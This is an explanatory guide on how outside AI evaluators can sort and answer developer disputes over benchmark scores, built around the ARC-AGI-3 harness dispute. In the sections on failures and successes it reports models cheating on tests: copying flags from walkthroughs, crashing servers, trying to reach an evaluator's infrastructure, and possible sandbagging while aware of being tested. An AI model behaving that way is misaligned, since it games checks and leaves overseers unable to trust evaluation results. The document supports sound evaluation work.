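# How third-party AI evaluators should handle corrections submitted by developers

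## What an outside evaluation measures and why developers dispute it

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models and reports the results. Governments, customers and researchers use these reports to compare models and to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Sometimes the developer replies that a result is wrong or that the evaluator used unsuitable settings. Such a reply is a developer correction, whether or not it includes evidence.

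In July 2026, OpenAI disputed its model GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made up of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed two features of the test software: it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. After OpenAI changed both, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had deliberately chosen a plain setup to make weaknesses visible and comparisons fairer. Both scores can be correct, because they describe the same model under different conditions. The disagreement is over which conditions the test should have had.

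### What goes into a score

A score describes how a model performs with a particular harness, budget, task environment and scoring rule. The harness is the software around the model during a test: the prompts, tools, memory, retries and the loop that connects them. Many papers call it a scaffold.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes heavy use of capture-the-flag challenges, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. These challenges show how the parts of an evaluation fit together. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, on a target computer, and the model has to break in and find it. The task environment consists of the target, the machine the model works from, and the network between them. The harness first sends the model a prompt that gives the goal, the limits and the available tools. The model returns some reasoning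 and a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the record back, and this may go on for hundreds of rounds. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so on a long task the harness must eventually drop old material or replace it with a summary (compaction). The loop ends when the model submits an answer or exhausts its budget: the tokens (fragments of words), attempts, time or money that the evaluator allows. The evaluator then applies the scoring rule, which is very simple here because the submitted string either matches the flag or does not.

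Changing any of these parts can change the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that, on the company's own simulated networks for cyberattack tests, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that used compaction. The playbook also cites a UK AISI test in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off at the top. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for that model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

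The test environment can fail without anyone noticing. Engineers at Anthropic found that a momentary memory spike can crash a container, the sealed-off space in which a task runs, if its hard memory limit leaves no headroom. The crash can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Scoring also goes wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases from several evaluators, including a scoring bug in the software-task suite HCAST that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

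Even when every attempt is scored correctly, the evaluator must choose how to count successes. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. An evaluator who allows five attempts will record a solve about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if one success is enough, but only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵) if all five must succeed.

The model's name also does not fully identify what the evaluator tested. The company that hosts a model may shorten its context window or run it at lower numerical precision. An error in the chat template, the markup that separates one message from the next, can also make the answers worse. These defects are serving faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, considers any two scores hard to compare because so much can vary between tests.

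Evaluators therefore begin with elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, harness, settings and budget so that a model shows the ability in question. In its best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that default settings may hide an ability, while settings fitted too closely to the test tasks inflate the score. The network adds that elicitation need not aim at the most a model could ever do, because the effort required depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

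### Why a failure tells less than a success

A model that never finds the flag scores zero, whatever the reason. It may lack the skill, but the harness may also have cut off part of the instructions, the target may have crashed, or the budget may have run out a step too soon. The model may also have refused because its developer trained it to decline hacking requests, or it may have underperformed strategically, which researchers call sandbagging.

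A claim about capability usually has the form "under some reasonable setup, this model can do X". One real success establishes the claim, but a failure rules out only the setup that produced it. To conclude that the model *cannot* do X, an evaluator has to argue that no other reasonable setup would have changed the outcome. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score as a lower bound when performance is still rising with more effort. As a developer, OpenAI has an interest in this advice, but the advice is sound. In the logs that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks on some benchmarks. On a customer-service benchmark for airline bookings, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered one measure, which requires success on all five attempts, by nearly 50%.

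A recorded success may also be false. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole in the task or its scoring instead of doing the intended work. Contamination means that the model saw the tasks or answers in training, or could look them up during the test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched logs from past tests for both and found models that took flags from online walkthroughs. On one cyber benchmark, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and these false solves made up at least 4.8% of the logs. The confirmed rates on the other benchmarks were a few tenths of a percent or lower, but these are also minimums.

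UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one case, a configuration mistake had made a cyber task impossible, so failing it was no measure of the model's skill. Instead of solving the task, the model tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service.

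The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a published number. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarises performance as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11.3 hours when it marked cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it let them count. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure only after someone has checked how the model achieved it.

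### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

Besides testing what a model can do, evaluators test its safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to stop it from giving dangerous help, and its propensities, how it tends to behave when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives its users. The network's document separates both from capability testing. This distinction is useful because an event that counts as a finding in one kind of test can spoil another. For example, a safeguard test measures refusals, which in a capability test would hide the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

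A better harness can therefore make a developer's model look worse or better. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build a harness that carried a jailbreak (a pattern of text that gets past a model's refusals) from one turn to the next. As intended, this strengthened the attack and made the safeguards look weaker.

The correct setup is less clear for propensities, since a new harness may change the behaviour itself. OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should handle such claims. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging and found little or none in its answers, but 52% of the reasoning records from that test contained signs that the model suspected its behaviour was being evaluated.

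Capability tests come in two designs. A standardised comparison holds the setup fixed across models, so differences in score reflect the models. A strongest-setup evaluation aims to measure the best performance a capable user could credibly get from one model. ARC Prize's plain harness follows the first design, and much of OpenAI's complaint reads like a demand for the second.

### Who tests, and with what access

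Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI, and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research, do some outside evaluations, often by agreement with the developer. Benchmark organisations can test a released model without special permission through its API, the interface that any paying customer's software uses.

Before a model is released, outside evaluators depend on its developer for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this access is often black-box, meaning evaluators can query the model and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning, but cannot inspect its internals. Time is also short. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for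 most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to build a harness for the model or repeat failed tests, steps that would catch many of the faults developers later complain about.

METR had more access and information when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final version, a second version that METR calls "railfree", the raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex as a harness. In exchange, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it. It also conceded that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

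Some developers see a result before the public does. UK AISI also aims to report to companies before deployment. Other findings come out at launch, when a company cites outside tests as evidence that its model is safe to release, and some reach the developer only after they are public. The timing affects how visible a correction is. If a developer spots a fault in a draft, the evaluator can fix it before any outsider sees the original number. If a developer challenges a result after publication, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, two numbers circulate and readers have to choose between them.

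### Why evaluators can neither dismiss corrections nor take them on trust

The developer knows things that the evaluator does not, such as the format of the training data, the settings its own products use and the way its servers deliver the model. OpenAI could point out that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, which an evaluator could not have learned from a low score. Kirgis and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem, in which developers' own training makes models perform worse in open-source harnesses. UK AISI asks for technical discussions with a company's staff before and during testing for this sort of reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large gaps. On OpenAI's complaint, The Decoder's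 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepting general-purpose settings that any API user can turn on.

But the developer also has a stake in the result, and it can report every number honestly while choosing to investigate only the scores it dislikes. This is not a reason to assume bad faith. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. But question-and-answer tests have fewer settings to dispute than long agent tasks, so scores on agent tasks may not agree as closely.

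An evaluator needs a way to tell a fault in the setup from a limit of the model. METR proposed one in its March 2024 guidelines. It called a failure "spurious" if it is unrelated to the model's underlying ability and could be removed by a bug fix, a little training or modest work on the harness, provided the same fix would work for nearly all other tasks. One example is a prompt that accidentally cuts off the instructions. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR added a middle group, "tradeoffs", in which a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. For example, having an agent check every step reduces mistakes but may make it run out of tokens.

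The evaluator fixes spurious failures even in the final test. It tries to fix real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, and leaves any that remain in the final test. It can treat tradeoffs as either kind. METR was stricter about discounting successes, because someone who wants a model to look harmless can declare its successes spurious. Before altering and rerunning a task because a success seemed spurious, METR wanted a clear bug or a new human trial showing that the task had become much easier.

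METR called all this "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation by the method, and no experiment had confirmed that the groups are natural. The ARC-AGI-3 complaint shows that they can be hard to tell apart. METR lists loss of earlier context under all three headings. It is spurious when a bug truncates the prompt, a tradeoff when the harness omits old material to save space and the model loses something important, and real when the model cannot compress what it needs into the window. OpenAI argued as though the failure were spurious, but ARC Prize's harness was discarding old moves on purpose to stay within a length limit.

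## How a correction is submitted and sorted

A developer's claim must be specific enough for the evaluator to check. For example, the evaluator can check its own code if told "your harness deleted the model's reasoning after each move," but it can't test "the score looks too low." Developers have few rules to go by. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for how companies work with outside assessors as nascent, and notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators working without uniform rules, in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess.

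For now, each evaluator has to write its own procedure. The best time is before testing, when neither side knows whom the rules will favour.

### What published rules allow

The closest thing to a shared standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that Stosz chairs. Staff at the evaluator METR contributed to it, according to METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions as sufficient access to the model, adequate computing power, enough time, and autonomy for the evaluator over the scope of the test, its methods and the presentation of the results. Under this last condition, a developer can argue for a different harness or milder wording, but the evaluator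 decides whether to make the change.

SecureBio, which tests models for abilities relevant to biosecurity, helped develop AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard. Before publishing a report, it sends the developer a copy to check for confidential business information, which SecureBio can then remove from the public version. The developer has no authority to remove results to hide the model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up, and it publishes errata when it finds mistakes.

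A developer who notices a wrong setting in SecureBio's draft could presumably point it out. But SecureBio's principles do not mention factual corrections at this stage or set a length for the review.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets stricter limits on outside influence. ARC Prize tells developers that its tests are not a tool for iterative development and that they should not expect repeated rounds of optimisation based on its feedback. Sponsors, who include AI labs, have no say over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Under these rules, a developer can reasonably report a faulty run but cannot keep asking for new runs with adjusted settings until the score improves. ARC Prize gives a general email address for feedback but has no published procedure for contesting a score.

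The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, puts more weight on discussion. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that member companies use or have considered, which the forum says are not prescribed standards. It favours repeated feedback between reviewers and developers in "holistic reviews", in which an outsider examines how a developer reasons from test results to a claim that a model is safe. Discussion suits these reviews because the outsider is checking the developer's own argument and may have misunderstood it. Discussion is riskier when the outsider has designed the test, because each round gives the developer another chance to shape the method.

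Brundage and colleagues come closest to recommending a correction procedure. They want audits to give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. For disagreements that remain, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from those of company employees.

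The published policies are fairly clear about confidentiality and who makes the final decision, but much less clear about how a complaint is handled. Neither SecureBio nor ARC Prize states how long a developer has to raise one, what evidence it must send, or when it will get an answer.

### How auditors, hardware makers and antivirus testers do it

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has long sent agencies its draft reports for comment. Agencies usually have between 7 and 30 days to respond. Under the *Government Auditing Standards*, which GAO issues, auditors must evaluate comments that conflict with their findings. They change the report if a comment is valid and the evidence supports it. Otherwise they explain in the report why they disagree. An agency cannot delay a report by staying silent, because the auditors may publish without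 its comments and state that it provided none. GAO normally prints the agency's letter, so readers can see the objection in the agency's own words.

AI evaluators could adopt all of this, but they cannot copy GAO's legal right to see agency records. A GAO auditor can often check an agency's claim against documents that an AI evaluator would have to request from the developer.

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies run the tests themselves, submit their results with code and logs, and then review one another's submissions. Under the rules of MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, a company that objects to a rival's entry must do so by a deadline and cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A review committee decides by consensus or vote. If it upholds the objection, the submitter must fix the problem by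 a further deadline, or the result may have to be moved to a division with looser rules or withdrawn.

That degree of precision would help AI evaluators a good deal, but the rivalry is harder to reproduce. MLPerf competitors have a strong incentive to look for mistakes that make a rival's product look better than it is, while a developer reading a draft evaluation usually sees only its own model's results.

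The members of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization include antivirus vendors and the laboratories that test their products. Under its testing protocol, a laboratory issues a test plan in advance, and vendors can comment on it. The plan covers how the laboratory will handle disputes and sets aside time for feedback and any retests, so vendors know how to contest a result before they see it. An AI evaluator could do the same by including its correction rules with the description of its harness and budget.

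### From submission to written answer

An intake procedure for AI evaluations can combine these features in six steps. AI evaluators have no agreed practice to copy, so the support for these steps comes from the older procedures and from argument.

1. The evaluator sets a review window before testing starts. It might give the developer ten working days with the draft. That falls within GAO's range and also fits ARC Prize's timetable, which requires publication within 30 days of a model's release or, if the model is already public, within 30 days of the end of testing. If the developer does not reply, the evaluator publishes on schedule. The developer can still submit a correction later, but it can no longer delay the report.

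2. The developer sends its claim through one channel, such as a dedicated email address. ARC Prize builds personal as well as contractual relationships with researchers at AI labs. These help with technical work, but they also make it easy for a complaint to reach a tester in a private conversation. The tester should then ask the developer to submit it properly. Requests to remove confidential information belong in a separate document, because a developer may be entitled to a redaction and is never entitled to a different finding.

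3. The evaluator records the date, the model version and whether the developer had already seen the score. An objection to a setting is more persuasive if the developer raised it before the result came in. A developer who received a description of the harness two weeks before the test, and complained only after a low score, should explain the delay.

4. The evaluator checks that the evidence is complete and returns the submission if it is not. ARC Prize already does something similar with entries from the public that it has selected for verification: it may return or reject an entry that it cannot run without manual troubleshooting. A small evaluator has to protect its time in this way. The requirement should still fit the claim, and nobody needs a runnable configuration to show that a report misspells a model's name.

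5. Someone without a stake in the answer decides. ARC Prize requires its staff and board members to disclose shares, advisory roles and previous or pending employment at any lab whose models it tests, and to withdraw from decisions about testing or publishing that lab's results. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 because its employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. ARC Prize's wording covers the first and last of these. Money is not the only source of bias, however. The engineer who built the harness may be reluctant to admit that it was faulty, so that engineer should supply information and leave the decision to a colleague.

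6. The evaluator answers in writing by a date that it has announced. It accepts the claim, rejects it, accepts part of it, or states that the evidence does not settle the matter. In each case it gives its reasons and tells the developer whether it will change the text, run the test again or leave the result alone.

An intake procedure that records a date, a stated reason and a piece of evidence for every change to a draft makes concessions to the developer easier to spot, but it cannot remove the developer's leverage over the evaluator. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this kind of leverage. The evaluator should keep the record of changes itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns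 that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the independence of an assessment, or at least make it less credible.

### What a submission should contain

For any claim that a score is wrong, the evaluator should ask for the following:

- The exact setting, task or sentence in dispute. On ARC Prize's benchmarks this could be a line in the public configuration file, which gives the model's name, its reasoning level and its token limit.
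- The expected effect on the score, including its direction and rough size. The developer should commit to this before the evaluator runs anything again. If it predicts a gain of two points and the score rises by twenty, either the diagnosis was wrong or something else changed as well.
- Logs that show the fault occurring. A low score together with a theory about its cause is not enough.
- A configuration that the evaluator can run without the developer's help. ARC Prize asks for this in the public entries that it verifies. The whole system must start from a single notebook (a file of executable code) and finish in under 12 hours.
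- Whether ordinary users can obtain the same setting, and at what price. ARC Prize accepts a public entry for verification only if any outside API that it calls is publicly and commercially available. A private setting may still be relevant in some evaluations, but the evaluator has to know that it is private before it can say what the new score describes.
- What else the developer tried, including changes that lowered the score or made no difference.

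A simple calculation shows why the last request is justified, even though developers may find it intrusive. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model has a 50% chance of solving each one independently. By luck alone, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the developer tries ten equally good harnesses, runs each once and submits only the best result, that result will average about 58%. An evaluator who does not know about the other nine runs could mistake the extra eight points for the effect of repairing a fault.

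Developers cannot always supply logs, sometimes because of the evaluator's own security rules. ARC Prize requires the companies whose models it tests to retain no data from its semi-private tasks, the hidden set it uses for its main published scores. A company that complies has no record of the disputed run. SecureBio does not give developers the solutions or scoring information for its private tests, and it reports only summary statistics so that nobody can train a model towards particular tasks. These precautions are sensible, but they leave developers unable to prove that a particular grader is broken.

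The evaluator should therefore ask only for evidence that the developer could have. The developer can demonstrate the problem on public tasks, as OpenAI did when it presented its case about ARC-AGI-3. Public tasks are an imperfect substitute, though. When ARC Prize verifies a public entry on that benchmark, it treats the public and semi-private scores as consistent if they are within 15 percentage points of each other. The developer can also describe a symptom, such as a score of zero on every task requiring a file upload, and the evaluator can search its own logs for the cause.

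### Six types of correction

Once a submission is complete, the evaluator should sort it, because different types of correction need different evidence and lead to different remedies.

| Type of correction | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error in the report | The report gives the wrong access dates or miscopies a score. | The passage, and the record that contradicts it |
| Serving fault | The host shortens the model's context window, so long tasks fail. | Logs from the time of the test, and a comparison with a sound connection |
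| Broken task or grader | A configuration mistake makes a cyber task impossible to solve. | A correct answer that the grader rejects, a wrong answer that it accepts, or proof that no answer can succeed |
| Wrong model version or setting | The evaluator runs a model at low reasoning effort and labels the result "high". | The run's own records, set against the test plan and the report |
| Insufficient elicitation or budget | The model was still improving when its tokens ran out. | Runs with and without the change, all else equal, and a list of the other changes tried |
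| Disagreement over interpretation | The developer accepts the score but denies that it shows a dangerous ability. | A reasoned argument that cites the published evidence |

Factual errors are usually the quickest to settle. SecureBio, for example, publishes which model configurations it used and when it had access, and a developer can check both against its own records. The evaluator can normally correct the text without retesting the model, although a mistake in an input may mean repeating a calculation.

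Many developers host their own models, so a developer that reports a serving fault has often caused it. That developer has the best evidence of the fault, but it could also improve the model while repairing the server. A better score after the repair proves little unless the developer can show that the fault was present during the original test and that the model has not changed since. Evaluators sometimes notice serving problems themselves. ARC Prize finds that timeouts and failed retries are more common at higher reasoning levels, and if it cannot complete a level reliably, it leaves that level out and explains why. When a developer does not offer its open model through an API, ARC Prize uses another public provider, so a third company may hold the relevant server logs.

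A broken task or grader can affect the results of every model tested, so an evaluator who fixes a grader for one developer has to check how the fix changes everyone else's results. Developers' own tests have similar faults. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who repeat them often find implementation errors, scoring biases or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

A wrong version or setting is easy to confuse with insufficient elicitation, and developers have an incentive to blur the two, because "you used the wrong setting" sounds like a mistake the evaluator must fix. The evaluator can tell them apart by checking its own plan. If the plan called for high reasoning effort and the run used low, the setting was wrong. Similarly, METR received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it would have made a version error if it had reported one's results under the other's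 name. But if the evaluator used the setting it had announced and the developer would have preferred another, the claim is about elicitation. This is a good reason to write the plan down before the test, as the antivirus laboratories do.

By that test, OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 concerns elicitation, because ARC Prize ran the evaluation it meant to run. OpenAI's reply supplied much of what an evaluator should ask for, including scores with and without the disputed settings. ARC Prize's policy now allows two separately labelled results, one from its standard harness and one from a harness that uses the provider's own features for managing context.

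Requests for a larger budget belong in the same category. UK AISI's experiment with 100 million tokens shows that such requests can have merit, but they may also exceed a published limit. ARC Prize, for example, spends no more than $10,000 on a run, so a developer who wants it to spend more is asking for a change of policy.

Disagreements over interpretation rarely require another run. If the evaluator still believes its conclusion, it keeps it, and it can print the developer's objection beside its own reply, as GAO does. Some objections justify changing the text. For example, if a report states that a model "cannot" break into a network after testing only one setup, the evaluator should rewrite the sentence.

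Submissions will often mix several types. A developer might report three broken tasks, ask for a new harness and object to a headline, all in one message. The evaluator should answer each part separately, so that strong evidence about the broken tasks does not lend support to the request for a harness. When a claim is hard to classify, the evaluator can ask what accepting it would do. Repairing a server, a grader or a mislabelled run restores the test the evaluator described. A new harness or a larger budget creates different conditions, and the evaluator must decide whether a score under them would still answer its original question.

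## Deciding whether a changed setup still answers the same question

A developer can be right about a setup without that justifying a new score. Suppose an evaluator compares six models, allowing each 10 million tokens per task, and a developer then shows that its model solves more tasks with 100 million. If the evaluator puts the higher score in the table, it will be comparing one model on a large budget with five on a small one, and readers will no longer know which model is better. But if the evaluator had published the original score as the most the model can do, the same evidence would prove the report wrong. The evaluator should therefore return to the claim it wanted the score to support before it spends money on checking the developer's numbers.

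### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook of 29 May 2026 sorts these claims by kind and matches each kind with a harness and the evidence a report should give. OpenAI disputed its ARC-AGI-3 score two months later.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the model can do tasks of a certain type when the setup draws out its best credible performance. | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use, including tools and budget | The harness, effort, budget and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
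| Controlled comparison: one model outperforms another under a shared setup. | Fixed tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance | The tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget and cost, and the known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand a determined attack. | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, the harness, and the effort allowed |

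Strong elicitation corresponds to a strongest-setup evaluation, and controlled comparison to a standardised one. (Corrections to safeguard tests raise problems of their own, which a later section covers.)

A developer might ask the evaluator to switch on a memory feature. In a strongest-setup evaluation, the evaluator should agree if a capable user would have the feature on. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure in this setting, because the score then does not measure the ability the report says it does. In a standardised comparison, the evaluator can agree only if the other models get something equivalent. OpenAI also allows for comparisons in which each model runs in its own optimised setup, if the report labels them as comparisons between systems. These differ from comparisons of models, but a company choosing a product may find them more useful.

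OpenAI cites METR's time horizon as an example of an appropriately fixed setup. METR uses the same tasks, scoring, statistical fitting and small set of reusable harnesses for all the estimates it reports together. When it enlarged its task suite and switched evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. An evaluator can therefore improve a standardised comparison and keep it valid, as long as it does not apply the improvement to only one model.

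The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document of July 2026 makes a different distinction, between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator judges them. Judging should always be comparable, with the same criteria and the same graders for every model. How strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. The network reasons that an evaluator who uses a prompt poorly suited to a model learns little about what the model could do with a better one.

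This is why an evaluator who repairs a grader has to regrade every model. There is no similar fixed rule for handling a developer's request for a different prompt.

The network wrote its guidance for automatically graded question sets, not agent tests or safeguard tests, although it expects many of the practices to apply to agents too. It also asks evaluators to test models, as far as is practical, under the conditions in which people will use them. This can make results harder to compare, because two companies' products may store and summarise earlier work in different ways. The evaluator then has to choose between realistic conditions and comparable results, and the ARC-AGI-3 dispute is largely about that choice.

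### What OpenAI found wrong with the ARC-AGI-3 harness

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how few actions it needs, relative to people. For each level of a game, ARC Prize sets the baseline at the median number of actions among the human players who completed it. Time and tokens do not count towards the score. People can solve every game, but not everyone is efficient. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

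GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, up from 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how models arrived at scores like these. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to look at Sol's own attempts. OpenAI found the results hard to reconcile with Sol's record elsewhere, which included finishing the video game Pokémon FireRed. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress.

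OpenAI traced much of the trouble to Sol losing its private reasoning and old messages. Sol uses its reasoning to work out what the game's rules might be and what to try next. At each turn it could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also began to lose sight of its early moves.

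OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, which can carry a model's reasoning from one request to the next. It also replaced deleting old messages with compaction, which gave the model a summary of earlier play, and changed the limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens. OpenAI considers the two limits similar because most of the text is game grids, in which each character is one token.

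On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about one sixth as many output tokens. In one game, Sol completed all six levels, while no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

These figures are easy to confuse with the later ones for GPT-6 Astra because they come from two sets of games and several harnesses.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
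| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's version, with reasoning retained and compaction on | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness | Semi-private | 99.9% |

OpenAI measured a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, a factor of about 2.9. Comparing 38.3% with Sol's semi-private score of 7.8% gives a factor of nearly five, but part of that comes from changing the games. Sol's semi-private score with the new settings can't be inferred from the public result. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to do better on the semi-private ones, yet Sol did worse on them under the official harness.

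For the same reason, OpenAI's result does not establish the claim in The Decoder's headline that Sol beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test with the official harness, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI also changed two settings at once and published only their combined effect. Separating their effects requires an ablation, a rerun with one change at a time, which the next section covers.

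### The case for a provider-neutral harness

ARC Prize wants to know how models compare when each one uses the same minimal interface. This interface, which it now calls the Standard harness, supplies all the information needed to solve a game and lets the model write notes for later, but the model has to decide what to write. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. On this view, choosing what to remember is part of the test, and an evaluator who hands that job to a company's context-management software has made the test easier.

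ARC Prize can also read the notes. When GPT-6 Astra played, they contained a compact shorthand that the model invented for tracking objects, rules and unfinished plans. Under the Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize passes along a block of reasoning that it cannot read. An organisation that wants to study how a model learns has good reason to prefer memory it can read.

It is also unclear where the additions would stop. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, describes ARC Prize's test of a harness built around particular public games. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game but still scored 0% on another. A developer free to choose its own harness could work hard on the games it had seen and learn little about how the model handles new ones.

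Even general-purpose tools can do the work a test is meant to measure. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The open-source harness let the model search a log of the game and write and run its own programs, and the model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. This is the vendor's own result, and the post includes no independent confirmation, but it fits what ARC Prize saw when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the research harness on which the Strands version builds. Astra wrote board parsers, search algorithms and a maze solver. ARC Prize treats such a result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

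ARC Prize's later figures are another argument for the Standard harness. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness and from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness. If strong models all score close to 100% with their own memory features, only the Standard harness can still rank them. However, under that harness Astra scored higher with reasoning set to "none" (35.2%) than with it set to "low" (17.5%), although more reasoning is supposed to help. Because ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average, we can't tell from the table how much of this is chance.

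### The case for settings that match deployment

OpenAI keeps its models' earlier reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, as it does in training, so customers of either product will not be using a version of Sol that loses its plan after each move. The 7.8% result is a poor guide if the evaluation is meant to tell those customers how well Sol learns an unfamiliar task.

OpenAI also did not build the settings specifically for this benchmark, and any developer can switch them on through the API. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts such settings. In public remarks reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if different providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable when the settings and the cost are clearly reported. In the quoted remarks, Chollet accepts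 the new settings without saying the old score was wrong, though The Decoder took them as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

OpenAI could also argue from ARC Prize's own rules, though it does not do so in its post. ARC Prize says that it tries to give every test-taker, human or machine, the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or context. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, while a model in the Standard harness has only what it wrote down. Retained reasoning therefore brings the model's situation closer to the human one, but code tools take it further away. ARC Prize could reply that a person's memory is part of the person, while an adapter is software around the model. But OpenAI trains its models to use this software, so it is hard to say whether the software is part of the model.

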